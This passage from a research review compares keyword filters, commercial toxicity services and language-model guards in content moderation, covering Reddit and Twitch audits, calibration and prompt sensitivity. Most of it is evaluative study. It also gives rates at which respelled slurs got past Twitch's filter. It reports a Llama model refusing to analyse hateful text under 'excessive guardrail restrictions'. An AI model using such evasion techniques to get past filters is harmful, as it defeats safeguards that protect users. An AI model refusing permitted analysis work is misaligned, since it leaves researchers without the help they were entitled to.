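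All these scores count the moderators' recorded decisions as correct. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined such decisions in 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals, 44% of them by bots such as Reddit's AutoModerator. Of these actions, 13.5% were on comments that at least one moderator had approved and another had removed, whether human or automated.

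Many of these disputes started with a keyword match. AutoModerator removed a comment by a user who jokingly called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. It removed another for containing "entrenched", because a ban on transgender topics listed the letters "tren", which is another instance of the Scunthorpe problem. In 93% of cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the bot had removed the comment and the person had restored it.

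The bots' exact share of the disputes is unclear. Alipour and colleagues report that cases involving a bot account for 46% of the actions in disputed cases, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. Both figures can be true of the same cases only if disputes solely between people average at least 27 actions per comment. By either figure, automated removals are a large part of the problem.

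People restored the comments containing "europoor" and "entrenched", so the final record is correct on those two. But in political subreddits, moderators rarely reversed removals triggered by words such as "idiot", even when users said they themselves were scrolling "like an idiot". These removals stay in the record, so a model that correctly passes such a comment is marked wrong. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs came from whole discussions that were reviewed together. A model that sees only one comment cannot predict that moderators will remove the thread around it.

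Alipour and colleagues tested six models on 24,000 comments, half of them disputed, and treated the last action on each comment as the right answer. The table gives macro-F1, on which random guessing would score at most about 0.5.

| Model | No dispute, people only | No dispute, bot involved | Dispute among people | Dispute involving a bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
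| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The models agreed with people who had overruled a bot almost as much as with people whose decisions nobody disputed. They agreed far less with bots that nobody had overruled. Some of those bots may have been enforcing conditions that can't be checked from the comment, such as a minimum account age. Others may have been making keyword mistakes that no moderator noticed. In either case, a model's disagreement with the bot is weak evidence that the model misread the comment.

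Even the best scores are low, partly because the comments are unusually hard to classify. Moderators had explicitly approved the acceptable ones, probably often after a user or a filter had flagged them. Better wording might have raised the scores of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, which received only one version of the prompt, while the four open models received eleven. None of the six models is close in ability to the strongest ones available now.

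Alipour and colleagues doubt that better models would solve the disputed cases. They trained another small model to predict the final decision from the comment and found that the text was less useful when people had disagreed. This shows that the comment alone is often not enough to determine the decision. It is still unclear whether a model could do better with the users' history and the moderators' private discussions, which people sometimes have and these models did not.

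### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose a community's moderators could agree on the right verdict for every comment after discussing it, but each of them, working alone, reaches that verdict with probability *q*. If a model reaches it with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, it will match the recorded decisions at a rate of

*m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

The second term covers comments that both the model and the moderator get wrong, where they agree because there are only two possible verdicts. If *q* is 0.9, a perfect model scores only 90%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. Two moderators working separately would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of comments, so a model that scores 86% would match a moderator's decisions more often than another moderator would.

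Disagreement between moderators does not explain every low score. GPT-3.5 scored 64% on the median subreddit. For a perfect model to score that low, *q* would have to be 0.64, and two moderators would agree on only 54% of comments, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With *q* at 0.9, a score of 64% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 68%. The formula also assumes that models and moderators make mistakes independently. If the same swear word misleads both, they agree more often without being more accurate.

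Moderators' mistakes are also lopsided. They look at most of what they remove, but nobody may have looked at a comment that stayed up. Suppose a replay uses 500 removed comments and 500 others, made up as follows:

| Comments | Number | Recorded as | Actually breaks a rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed by a person | 400 | violation | yes |
| Removed by a keyword filter, rightly | 70 | violation | yes |
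| Removed by a keyword filter, wrongly | 30 | violation | no |
| Stayed up, rightly | 450 | acceptable | no |
| Stayed up because nobody noticed | 50 | acceptable | yes |

A perfect model would flag 520 comments, and 50 of those flags would count as false alarms under the record. Its measured precision would be 90%, its recall 94% and its accuracy 92%. The record counts everything the keyword filter removed as a violation, so the filter's measured precision would be 100%, although its real precision is 70%. If a record includes a filter's own decisions, scoring the filter against it misses any false alarms that people did not reverse.

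The replay studies deal with automated removals in different ways:

| Study | What counts as a violation | Treatment of automated removals | What counts as acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | Comments removed by moderators | The account of the sampling does not separate bots from people | Comments not removed in the same period |
| Cao and colleagues | Clear violations picked by a moderator | None inherited, because the moderator labelled the texts afresh | 21 texts picked by the same moderator |
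| Kachwala and colleagues | Comments to which a moderator replied citing a rule | Dropped if the account's name looked like a bot's | A comment in the same discussion with no moderator action |
| Samory and colleagues (Lemmy) | Removals with a stated reason that matched a rule | Dropped only if part of a mass removal or later reversed | Random comments that stayed up |
| Alipour and colleagues | Comments whose last action was a removal | Kept, but scored separately | Comments whose last action was an approval |

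Each choice changes what the score measures. Samory and colleagues dropped reinstated comments, which removed many disputes from the Lemmy data and made the labels cleaner and the task easier. Kachwala and colleagues' filter on account names removes obvious bots, but their method also over-represents mild violations because moderators often delete serious ones without a public explanation. They also matched decisions made up to early 2023 with the rules in force in November 2025, which may not be the ones that applied at the time. Samory and colleagues used each Lemmy community's rules from the time of the removal.

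Inherited removals matter most for trained models. If a subreddit's filter deletes every comment containing "idiot", a model trained on the subreddit's removals can learn to do the same, and it will score well on test data that contain the same removals. A prompted model given only the written rules has no access to the filter's word list. Some of the advantage of trained models over prompted ones could therefore come from learning the list, although the published scores do not show how much.

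### The community's own keyword rules

These replays mostly compare language models with moderators and with each other. They rarely run the keyword rules that a community already uses, so they don't show how much a language model would add to those rules. Samory and colleagues' word-count classifier is the closest substitute for such rules, but it learned its weights from past removals, and nobody in the community wrote or corrected them.

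Cao and colleagues read the 41 rules of three subreddits and judged that methods such as regular expressions could not detect violations of 37 of them. They judged each rule as a whole from its description, rather than judging individual violations. No pattern can fully define a personal attack, for example, but a short list of insults may still catch many of the attacks that people post. Cao and colleagues also did not count how often users broke each rule, so the other four rules could account for anything from a few violations to most of them.

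Alipour and colleagues' logs nearly allow a direct comparison between bots and models, because they include the bots' decisions on the same comments that the models classified. But those decisions partly determined how the comments were grouped, so a bot is by definition wrong where a person restored a comment it had removed and right where nobody objected. The models' scores of 0.56 to 0.60 on the restored comments show that they can correct some of a filter's mistakes, but not how many new mistakes they would make on comments that the filter had correctly left alone.

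A fair comparison would run both systems on the same new comments before either could remove anything, and have several moderators judge the comments without knowing which ones each system had flagged. For older comments, researchers could rebuild part of a community's filter from its log, since some entries record the matched word, such as "tren". Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in Alipour and colleagues' logs have a usable reason, so the rebuilt list would be incomplete.

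## Audits and rollouts on live platforms

A moderation log covers only the messages that users posted, and it can mix the filter's decisions with human corrections. Researchers get cleaner evidence by sending messages with known labels to a live filter and recording which ones it blocks. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* with AutoMod, the tool that screens chat messages on the streaming service Twitch.

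The researchers first considered the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content. They needed one where they could post hate speech without the public seeing it, and they wanted a filter based on machine learning because auditing a blocklist would only show how complete the list was. Twitch met both criteria, since it lets anyone run an untagged private stream and describes AutoMod as a machine-learning tool. AutoMod's results nevertheless look much like those of a blocklist.

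### Hate speech in an empty channel

One automated account posted the messages. A second recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back for the streamer to approve or reject. Streamers can set each AutoMod filter to one of five levels, from off to maximum. For the main test, the researchers set all four discrimination filters to the maximum. These filters cover disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender.

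The test used over 107,000 comments from four collections. SBIC contains real social media posts, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from hate communities and their followers. ToxiGen's implied hate is machine-written, while people wrote DynaHate to fool hate classifiers. The researchers sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, including follow-up tests. Twitch kept banning their automated accounts, so they had to create about 30 of them.

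| Collection | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBIC | 19% | 9% | 10 |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% | 5 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% | 3 |
| All four | 22% | 16% | 6 |

On DynaHate, a flag from AutoMod gave practically no information about whether a message was hateful, much like a keyword filter's flag on matched sentences. DynaHate also supplied roughly three quarters of the hateful messages that AutoMod caught. Without DynaHate, AutoMod's overall recall would have been about 9% instead of 22%. Its recall on ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus together was 6.8%.

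The 9% for SBIC slightly overstates the false alarms. Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had called it offensive, so some of the posts counted as harmless had offended at least one annotator. This strict definition also makes the 19% recall more serious, because AutoMod missed about four fifths of the posts that every annotator found offensive.

Raising AutoMod's filter level barely increased the amount of implied hate it caught. Recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus was 5.3% at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the maximum. With a lower threshold, Perspective would have caught more of the hate in ToxiGen, but streamers could not get a similar improvement by changing AutoMod's settings.

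### Slurs and supportive messages

To find out what triggered Twitch's AutoMod, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed and checked that none contained a slur. When they replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group, AutoMod blocked all 110 posts.

Blocking the new versions was correct, since Twitch bans hateful slurs and they were plainly worse than the originals. In these messages, the insult alone had not triggered a block, but including a slur did. The experiment does not show how AutoMod treats a slur in a harmless sentence.

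Another experiment tested sensitive expressions that are not slurs. Twitch's guidelines allow some words that might otherwise break its policy if the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 expressions from SBIC and had GPT-4o write ten supportive, educational or neutral sentences using each one. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at its middle level and 98.5% at the maximum. One flagged sentence began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". In another test, AutoMod passed a message proposing a separate class for trans students so that they would not "gross me out".

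Moving from the middle level to the maximum raised the false alarm rate on these sentences by nine percentage points and recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus by about 0.1 points. The researchers chose expressions that were likely to cause false alarms, and most harmless messages contain none of them, so the 89.5% is not AutoMod's false positive rate in ordinary chat.

Respelled expressions usually got past AutoMod, Twitch's filter. For 50 other sensitive expressions, AutoMod flagged every sentence that used the normal spelling. It flagged only 42% when the word was misspelled but sounded the same, 22% with added spaces, 20% with punctuation inside the word and 4% with some letters replaced by symbols. It flagged none of the reversed words, though many readers would not recognise those either. For a few notorious terms, such as the n-word, AutoMod flagged every variant except the reversed one,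 perhaps because Twitch had listed those variants or trained the filter on many examples of them.

The researchers also tested whether earlier messages affected a verdict. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers inserted harmless messages between the hateful ones or changed the order. But the harmless messages were unrelated posts, which a careful moderator would also have ignored. A better test would use pairs in which the first message changes the meaning of the second, such as a question and its answer.

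Outside auditors cannot tell whether a keyword list or a trained model produced these results, because a trained model can also learn to flag slurs and little else. The effect on streamers would be the same either way.

### A fixed word block in front of the model

Some messages neither reached the viewer's screen nor entered AutoMod's queue of held messages. Most of these contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues concluded that Twitch blocks certain words across the whole service before AutoMod runs. Variants of the n-word were by far the most common, appearing almost 800 times in the blocked messages.

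This block works even when a streamer turns off all the AutoMod filters. Blocked messages never enter the queue, so a streamer cannot review or restore them there. Twitch's guidelines make exceptions for music and some empowering uses, but a fixed list cannot apply those exceptions.

The block also protected some groups more than others. With the race and religion filter off, the fixed block accounted for 37.4% of recall on hate against Black people, compared with 6.1% for hate against Jewish people and 8.6% for hate against Muslims, according to the study. Much of the difference comes from one heavily used word on a list, so someone who saw only the final results might give the trained filter too much credit for detecting racism against Black people.

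### Language models given Twitch's own rules

Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's community guidelines to seven open language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and asked them to judge 10,000 messages from the same collections, half of which were hateful.

| | Recall | F1 | False positive rate implied by these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoMod | 24% | 0.34 | about 17% |
| Seven language models | 72–86% | 0.69–0.79 | about 19–37% |

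Every model caught at least three times as much hate as AutoMod. The models also flagged more harmless messages, but the best compromise had a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of about 20%, only slightly higher than AutoMod's. Even the weakest model flagged a share of hateful messages roughly 35 percentage points higher than its share of harmless ones, compared with 7 points for AutoMod.

The language models may have been trained on some of these public collections, which would raise their scores. The comparison also leaves out speed, which matters in a live chat. Still, the smallest models are cheap to run, and all seven are now old. A platform could close much of the gap with models already available at the time of the audit.

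### Five services for sale

Companies that don't build their own filter can use a paid or free service. The audit of five such services by Hartmann and colleagues includes two of the datasets that Shukla and colleagues sent to Twitch, so comparing the two studies' results gives a rough idea of how AutoMod performs relative to those services.

| Filter | ToxiGen: recall / false positives | SBIC: recall / false positives |
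| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitch AutoMod | 7% / 2% | 19% / 9% |
| Perspective | 25% / 1% | 45% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 36% / 16% | 58% / 32% |
| OpenAI | 46% / 6% | 47% / 9% |
| Amazon | 48% / 7% | 75% / 13% |
| Google | 65% / 39% | 78% / 50% |

OpenAI's recall on ToxiGen is the value that fits its published accuracy. The two audits used different samples and labeling rules. For ToxiGen, Shukla and colleagues kept only texts that a classifier had rated clearly hateful or clearly harmless, which should have made AutoMod's task easier. All five services still separated the two better than AutoMod did.

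These services are trained classifiers, and Hartmann and colleagues tested how much their scores depend on the names of social groups. They took sentences that mention a minority and replaced only the word for the minority with a word for the majority. They made 25,738 sentence pairs this way from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of posts with mostly explicit hate.

Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate scores from all five services. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

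Such a bias may arise from data like HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority words used in the test were labeled as hate. A classifier that learned from similar data to treat those words as signs of hate would flag neutral sentences about gay people and miss insults that avoid naming them.

Hartmann and colleagues also hid words in misclassified texts to measure how much each word had contributed to the score. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" raised the hate scores of harmless texts, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered those of hateful texts. A word-count classifier would behave similarly, but the researchers applied the method only to errors, so the results help explain those errors without showing whether the services used context in the texts they judged correctly.

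Two of the researchers then read a sample of the errors. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms in the sample, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. The researchers also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful, which would mean the test labels were wrong in those cases.

The worst single result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the texts were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. Swapping group names did not reveal a comparably large bias in Google's scores. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, but they suspect that related words, such as the names of religions, were partly responsible.

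### What the companies had published

Developers who choose one of these services often have only the seller's account of how well it works. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had also published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for text like its own data, but a developer with a different kind of forum would have expected too much of Perspective.

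In the documentation for its other service, Google warned customers not to "depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Jigsaw explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 or 0.9, but most of the other companies gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests twice in 2024, a few months apart, and got consistent results. The companies may have changed their services since then.

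### Reddit's keyword rules

Reddit's AutoModerator, which volunteer moderators also call AutoMod, is unrelated to Twitch's AutoMod. Each Reddit community writes its own rules for the tool to run. Chad Birch built AutoModerator to help moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019).

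For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as volunteer Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators to learn how they used Automoderator, Reddit's rule-based filtering tool. Between March and October 2018, bots and people removed about 17.4 million posts, or 22% of all submissions to Reddit.

Moderators valued AutoModerator because it always applied their rules and could give users the reason for removing a post. It was useful even where it could not inspect the content. Robert Peck, a moderator of the picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that the tool checked image titles and looked for punctuation typical of automated spam accounts, and he called it "my most powerful tool". A pattern can match a spammer's habitual use of brackets exactly, so a language model would have no obvious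 advantage there.

The main complaint was that keyword rules could not distinguish using an offensive word from mentioning it. In 2016, people discussing Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women had to repeat the offensive word, and the rules flagged their posts. Users then asked moderators to restore the posts, which added to the work the tool was supposed to reduce. The disputed removals in more recent moderation logs follow the same pattern, and many of them began with a keyword match.

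Moderators also struggled to find out how well their rules worked. *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (Venkatagiri, 2020), a set of class notes on Jhaver and colleagues' study, lists a need for auditing tools that would help moderators tune AutoModerator. Better software could meet that need without replacing the keyword rules.

### The move to Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, in which moderators write a rule in ordinary language and a language model judges whether a post violates the rule's intent. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, criticised the "brittle keyword matching" of AutoModerator and said few people on a moderation team could understand AutoModerator, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

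Reddit moderators choose which rules the system should enforce. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that, for each rule, they can have it send suspected violations to a queue, filter them or remove them. They can also test a rule on old posts before turning it on and read the logged reasons for each action, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

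The trial on old posts is in effect a small replay test in each community, and it meets the earlier request for auditing tools. It also makes the language model's effect harder to isolate, because moderators who prefer Rules Hub may like its previews and plain-language rules as much as its verdicts. The right comparison would be a version of AutoModerator with the same previews.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, including some members of its moderator council. That is less than 1% of the site's 100,000 or more communities, and council members are probably more experienced than most volunteers. Newly created communities can now use the tool, and Reddit expects to extend it to others later in 2026. The company also said it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, which are the most likely to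 have long lists of keyword rules.

Reddit plans to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions with Rules Hub and two newer tools, Post & Comment Guidance and Safety Filters, but keep its other functions, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped test and prove the replacements. A spokesperson told IBTimes UK that Rules Hub would be optional for new communities and that the old tools would not disappear abruptly.

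All of this information comes from Reddit. The Next Web, Android Authority and IBTimes UK each give the number of test communities, but none gives the share of violations Rules Hub caught or the share of harmless posts it flagged. The replay studies on Reddit posts cannot provide these figures, because they tested other models with other prompts. Until Reddit or an outside auditor publishes error rates, the tests show only that hundreds of communities tried the system and that Reddit was satisfied enough to continue.

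The little evidence of moderators' reactions is second-hand. *Reddit mods*, a short news brief by Ray and Scott, relays a moderator's comment that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. It also quotes a Reddit vice-president as saying that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. One moderator's count cannot represent Reddit as a whole, but rules that depend on more than a post's text could plausibly explain it. Many communities use AutoModerator to hold posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the points earned from other users' votes. A language model that judges only a post's text could not enforce these thresholds. Reddit wants communities to rely less on them because they shut out genuine newcomers.

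## Errors that language models add

Replacing keyword rules with a language model removes some errors and introduces others. Moderators know that a rule listing "idiot" will always match comments containing the word. A language model's verdict on the same comment can change between runs or model versions, and can depend on how the policy is laid out or on the preceding message. Keyword filters have some of these problems too, so it helps to ask whether a fixed list or pattern could make each error as well.

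### Different verdicts on the same text

A language model computes a probability for each possible verdict. The software around it can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If the probability of "unsafe" is *p*, two random draws disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 48% when *p* is 0.6 but only 9.5% when *p* is 0.95, so random drawing mainly affects borderline texts.

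A language model can classify the same text differently from one run to the next, which a keyword filter never does. Developers can nearly remove this variation by changing one setting to use greedy decoding. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used greedy decoding to test six open general models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points and usually zero.

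Switching models has a much larger effect. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 54% of harmful ones.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, compared six open models on 50,800 posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers. Each model scored how well a post complied with its server's rules, from 0 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

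κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.253, so the models reached about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement, so it probably understates how often the models agreed that a post was acceptable.

Differences between commercial systems can also affect some groups more than others. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined the same hateful phrases with the names of 125 groups and scored the sentences with seven systems. The average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. That gap alone doesn't prove the systems would remove different messages, because the same score may mean different things in different systems.

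The gaps between groups within one system are stronger evidence. OpenAI's moderation service scored hateful sentences about Christians at 0.81 on average, and the same sentences about "woke people" at 0.42. Mistral's service scored them at 0.97 and 0.94. A platform that switched from OpenAI's service to Mistral's would treat attacks on these two groups more evenly, even if its policy stayed the same.

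Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence of praise, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work.

Word lists disagree too. For example, the C4 and Hatebase lists removed very different shares of the mentions of people on the same web pages. Anyone can find out why by comparing the lists, but not by comparing two models' weights. A list also stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a company can update a model that customers use over the internet. After such an update, GPT-3.5's recall on Reddit comments dropped partway through a study.

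### Small changes to the prompt

A policy-prompted model processes the policy and the message together, so the policy's wording and layout can affect the verdict even when its meaning stays the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify by having GPT-4o mini sort playlist requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. The requests came from a set of 2,115 texts that moderators had labelled.

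When the researchers rewrote the policy in several styles, the version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version gave the lowest. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though not in every category, so length alone does not explain the wordy version's low accuracy.

Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one written concisely, had accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, yet they produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. If two prompts each give the wrong verdict on 21% of texts, they could disagree on almost no texts, or on as many as 42% if they are never wrong about the same text. A developer who compares only the accuracies therefore can't tell whether changing the prompt will affect a few users or many.

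The order of the possible answers can also affect which errors a model makes. Hu asked models to choose between (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", then tried variations of the prompt on 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Rewording the instruction left the main type of error, false alarms or missed harm, unchanged in 11 combinations. Swapping the two letters reversed it in four, all involving Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B.

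A model's behaviour can shift a lot between set-ups. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts when Hu gave it two options, but it rated nearly every Mastodon post fully compliant when given six options and each server's rules. Most of those posts were probably harmless, but at the false positive rate Hu measured, the model would still have flagged many of them. The different texts may explain part of the shift, and the task format probably explains some of the rest.

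La Cava and Tagarelli's prompt was also inconsistent. It described 1 as the lowest score but listed 0 as an option, and only one of the six models ever used 0.

Small edits can have large effects on hand-written rules too. Removing `\b` from the pattern for "kill" makes it flag "skillet". A person can work out that effect by reading the pattern, but the effect of a new bullet point in a policy only becomes clear after testing, so language models make the problem worse. Trying several prompts, as Alipour and colleagues did with their four open models, shows how much a result depends on the wording of the prompt.

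### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Many services act on a model's confidence, for example by removing a post automatically above 0.9 and sending it to a person below that. This works as intended only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

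ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of verdicts in a group and *N* the total. Suppose a guard has a confidence of 0.95 on 80 texts and is right on 60 of them, or 75%. On another 20 texts its confidence is 0.60 and it is right on 12, or 60%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve data sets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 on users' prompts and from 0.11 to 0.28 on chatbots' answers. Several guards had confidence above 0.9 in most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but an ECE of 0.35, so a high F1 does not guarantee reliable confidence scores.

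Newer guards have the same weakness. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in their comparison but had less reliable confidence scores. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.09. In Hu's test, four guards averaged 0.13 on benchmarks that had no known overlap with their training data, compared with about 0.21 for the general models.

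A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still moderate poorly. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts.

A classifier's confidence should also fall when a case is debatable. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is a safety test in English and seven Southeast Asian languages that labels a text "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority. The three models examined usually scored these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a service that sends uncertain cases to people would have let the model decide many of the cases that most needed human review.

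Even perfect calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary traffic. On a test set where half the texts are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only 1% of incoming messages are harmful, and they otherwise resemble the test texts, the odds become

9 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.09

That is a probability of about 8%. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, while a moderator who took the score literally would expect only one in ten.

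Overconfidence is a new error compared with yes-or-no rules, but not compared with older trained classifiers. A keyword filter reports no confidence score, so it can't be overconfident. Its precision still needs measuring, and moderators who automatically remove everything it matches are in effect treating every match as certain. Word-count classifiers return confidence scores, which can also be miscalibrated.

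### Missing verdicts

A language model writes text, so it can return a refusal or an answer in the wrong format instead of a verdict, whereas a keyword filter always either finds a match or doesn't. In Hu's test, 2 of 8,388 outputs were unusable. At that rate, a service that checked a billion messages a day would get no verdict on about 240,000 of them, and its developers would need a rule for blocking or passing those messages.

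Some models refuse more often. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built a hate speech detector for English, French and Greek. They replaced the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had flagged so much in Hu's test, because of its "excessive guardrail restrictions". Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can evidently also stop it from analysing harmful text. Such refusals are probably most common on the worst messages, which are the most important to classify.

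La Cava and Tagarelli prevented invalid outputs with software that lets a model produce only permitted answers. This guarantees a verdict, but the verdict may not be useful. Llama gave nearly every Mastodon post the top score, always in the correct format.

### Verdicts that depend on the surrounding text

A language model's ability to use context is one of its main advantages, but context can also distort its verdict. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. They replaced every chatbot answer with a single space and asked the guards to judge the answer. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after a safe prompt and 16% to 29% after an unsafe one. Every answer was blank and therefore harmless, so the prompt alone must have caused the difference. Several of the newer guards that Lek and colleagues tested made the same kind of error.

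Tasawong and colleagues examined how Llama Guard 3 8B labelled pairs of prompts and answers. They counted a pair as correct only if the guard labelled both the prompt and the answer correctly.

| Prompt / answer | Main results for Llama Guard 3 8B |
| --- | --- |
| Safe / safe | 87% correct |
| Safe / harmful | Over 99% wrong, often because it labelled both halves safe |
| Harmful / safe | 41% labelled safe / safe |
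| Harmful / harmful | About 55% correct; 25% labelled safe / safe |

The labelling rules probably inflate the 99% figure. The researchers counted "sensitive" prompts as safe and "sensitive" answers as harmful, so a pair counted as a safe prompt with a harmful answer even when annotators had disagreed about both. The figure shows that the guard almost never made the distinction this benchmark required, but not that it misses 99% of plainly dangerous answers to innocent questions.

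The researchers then hid the prompt while the guard judged the answer. When a harmful prompt had a safe answer, the share of pairs in which the guard wrongly labelled both as harmful fell from 4% to 1%. But when both were harmful, the share in which it caught the prompt and missed the answer rose from 16% to 26%. The harmful prompt had made the guard more likely to label the answer harmful, which helped more often than it hurt because many of those answers were harmful. A guard that relies on this shortcut will do worst on refusals of harmful prompts and on harmful answers to innocent questions.

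A language-model classifier instructed to judge one part of a conversation can still react to another part. A keyword filter that checks only the answer can't make this mistake, because the prompt doesn't affect the match. A filter that checks the whole conversation as one text will flag it if the prompt contains a listed word, whatever the answer. More generally, text under review can influence any model that reads instructions, because the model receives the text and its instructions as one sequence of words.

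Information about the speaker can also change verdicts. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of a speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that some hate speech verdicts flipped, more often for some ethnicities than for others. The four models they tested reacted to indirect signs such as dialect as well as to direct statements, though the larger models' verdicts flipped less often. Word lists have a similar bias even without information about the speaker, as the dialect gap in C4's list showed.

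### Uneven performance across languages

Liartis and colleagues' detector can be used to compare a word list with a language model in three languages. One route matches words from the list and uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to classify whether each match is offensive in context. The other uses Claude to classify the text without the list. The full system flags a text if either route does. The researchers tested it on 1,600 tweets labelled by experts in online safety.

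| | English | French | Greek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the word list | 3,904 | 1,644 | 288 |
| List route: precision / recall | 94% / 29% | 100% / 29% | 87% / 30% |
| Claude without the list: precision / recall | 93% / 76% | 96% / 86% | 76% / 87% |
| Full system: precision / recall | 92% / 89% | 96% / 91% | 75% / 92% |

Claude found as much of the hate in Greek as in French but raised far more false alarms. The Greek tweets came from a collection of offensive language in general, so the non-hateful ones may have contained more insults that resembled hate speech. Language is still a plausible cause of the extra false alarms, because a much smaller model chosen for Greek, Llama-Krikri 8B, had higher precision in the full system (82%, with 86% recall).

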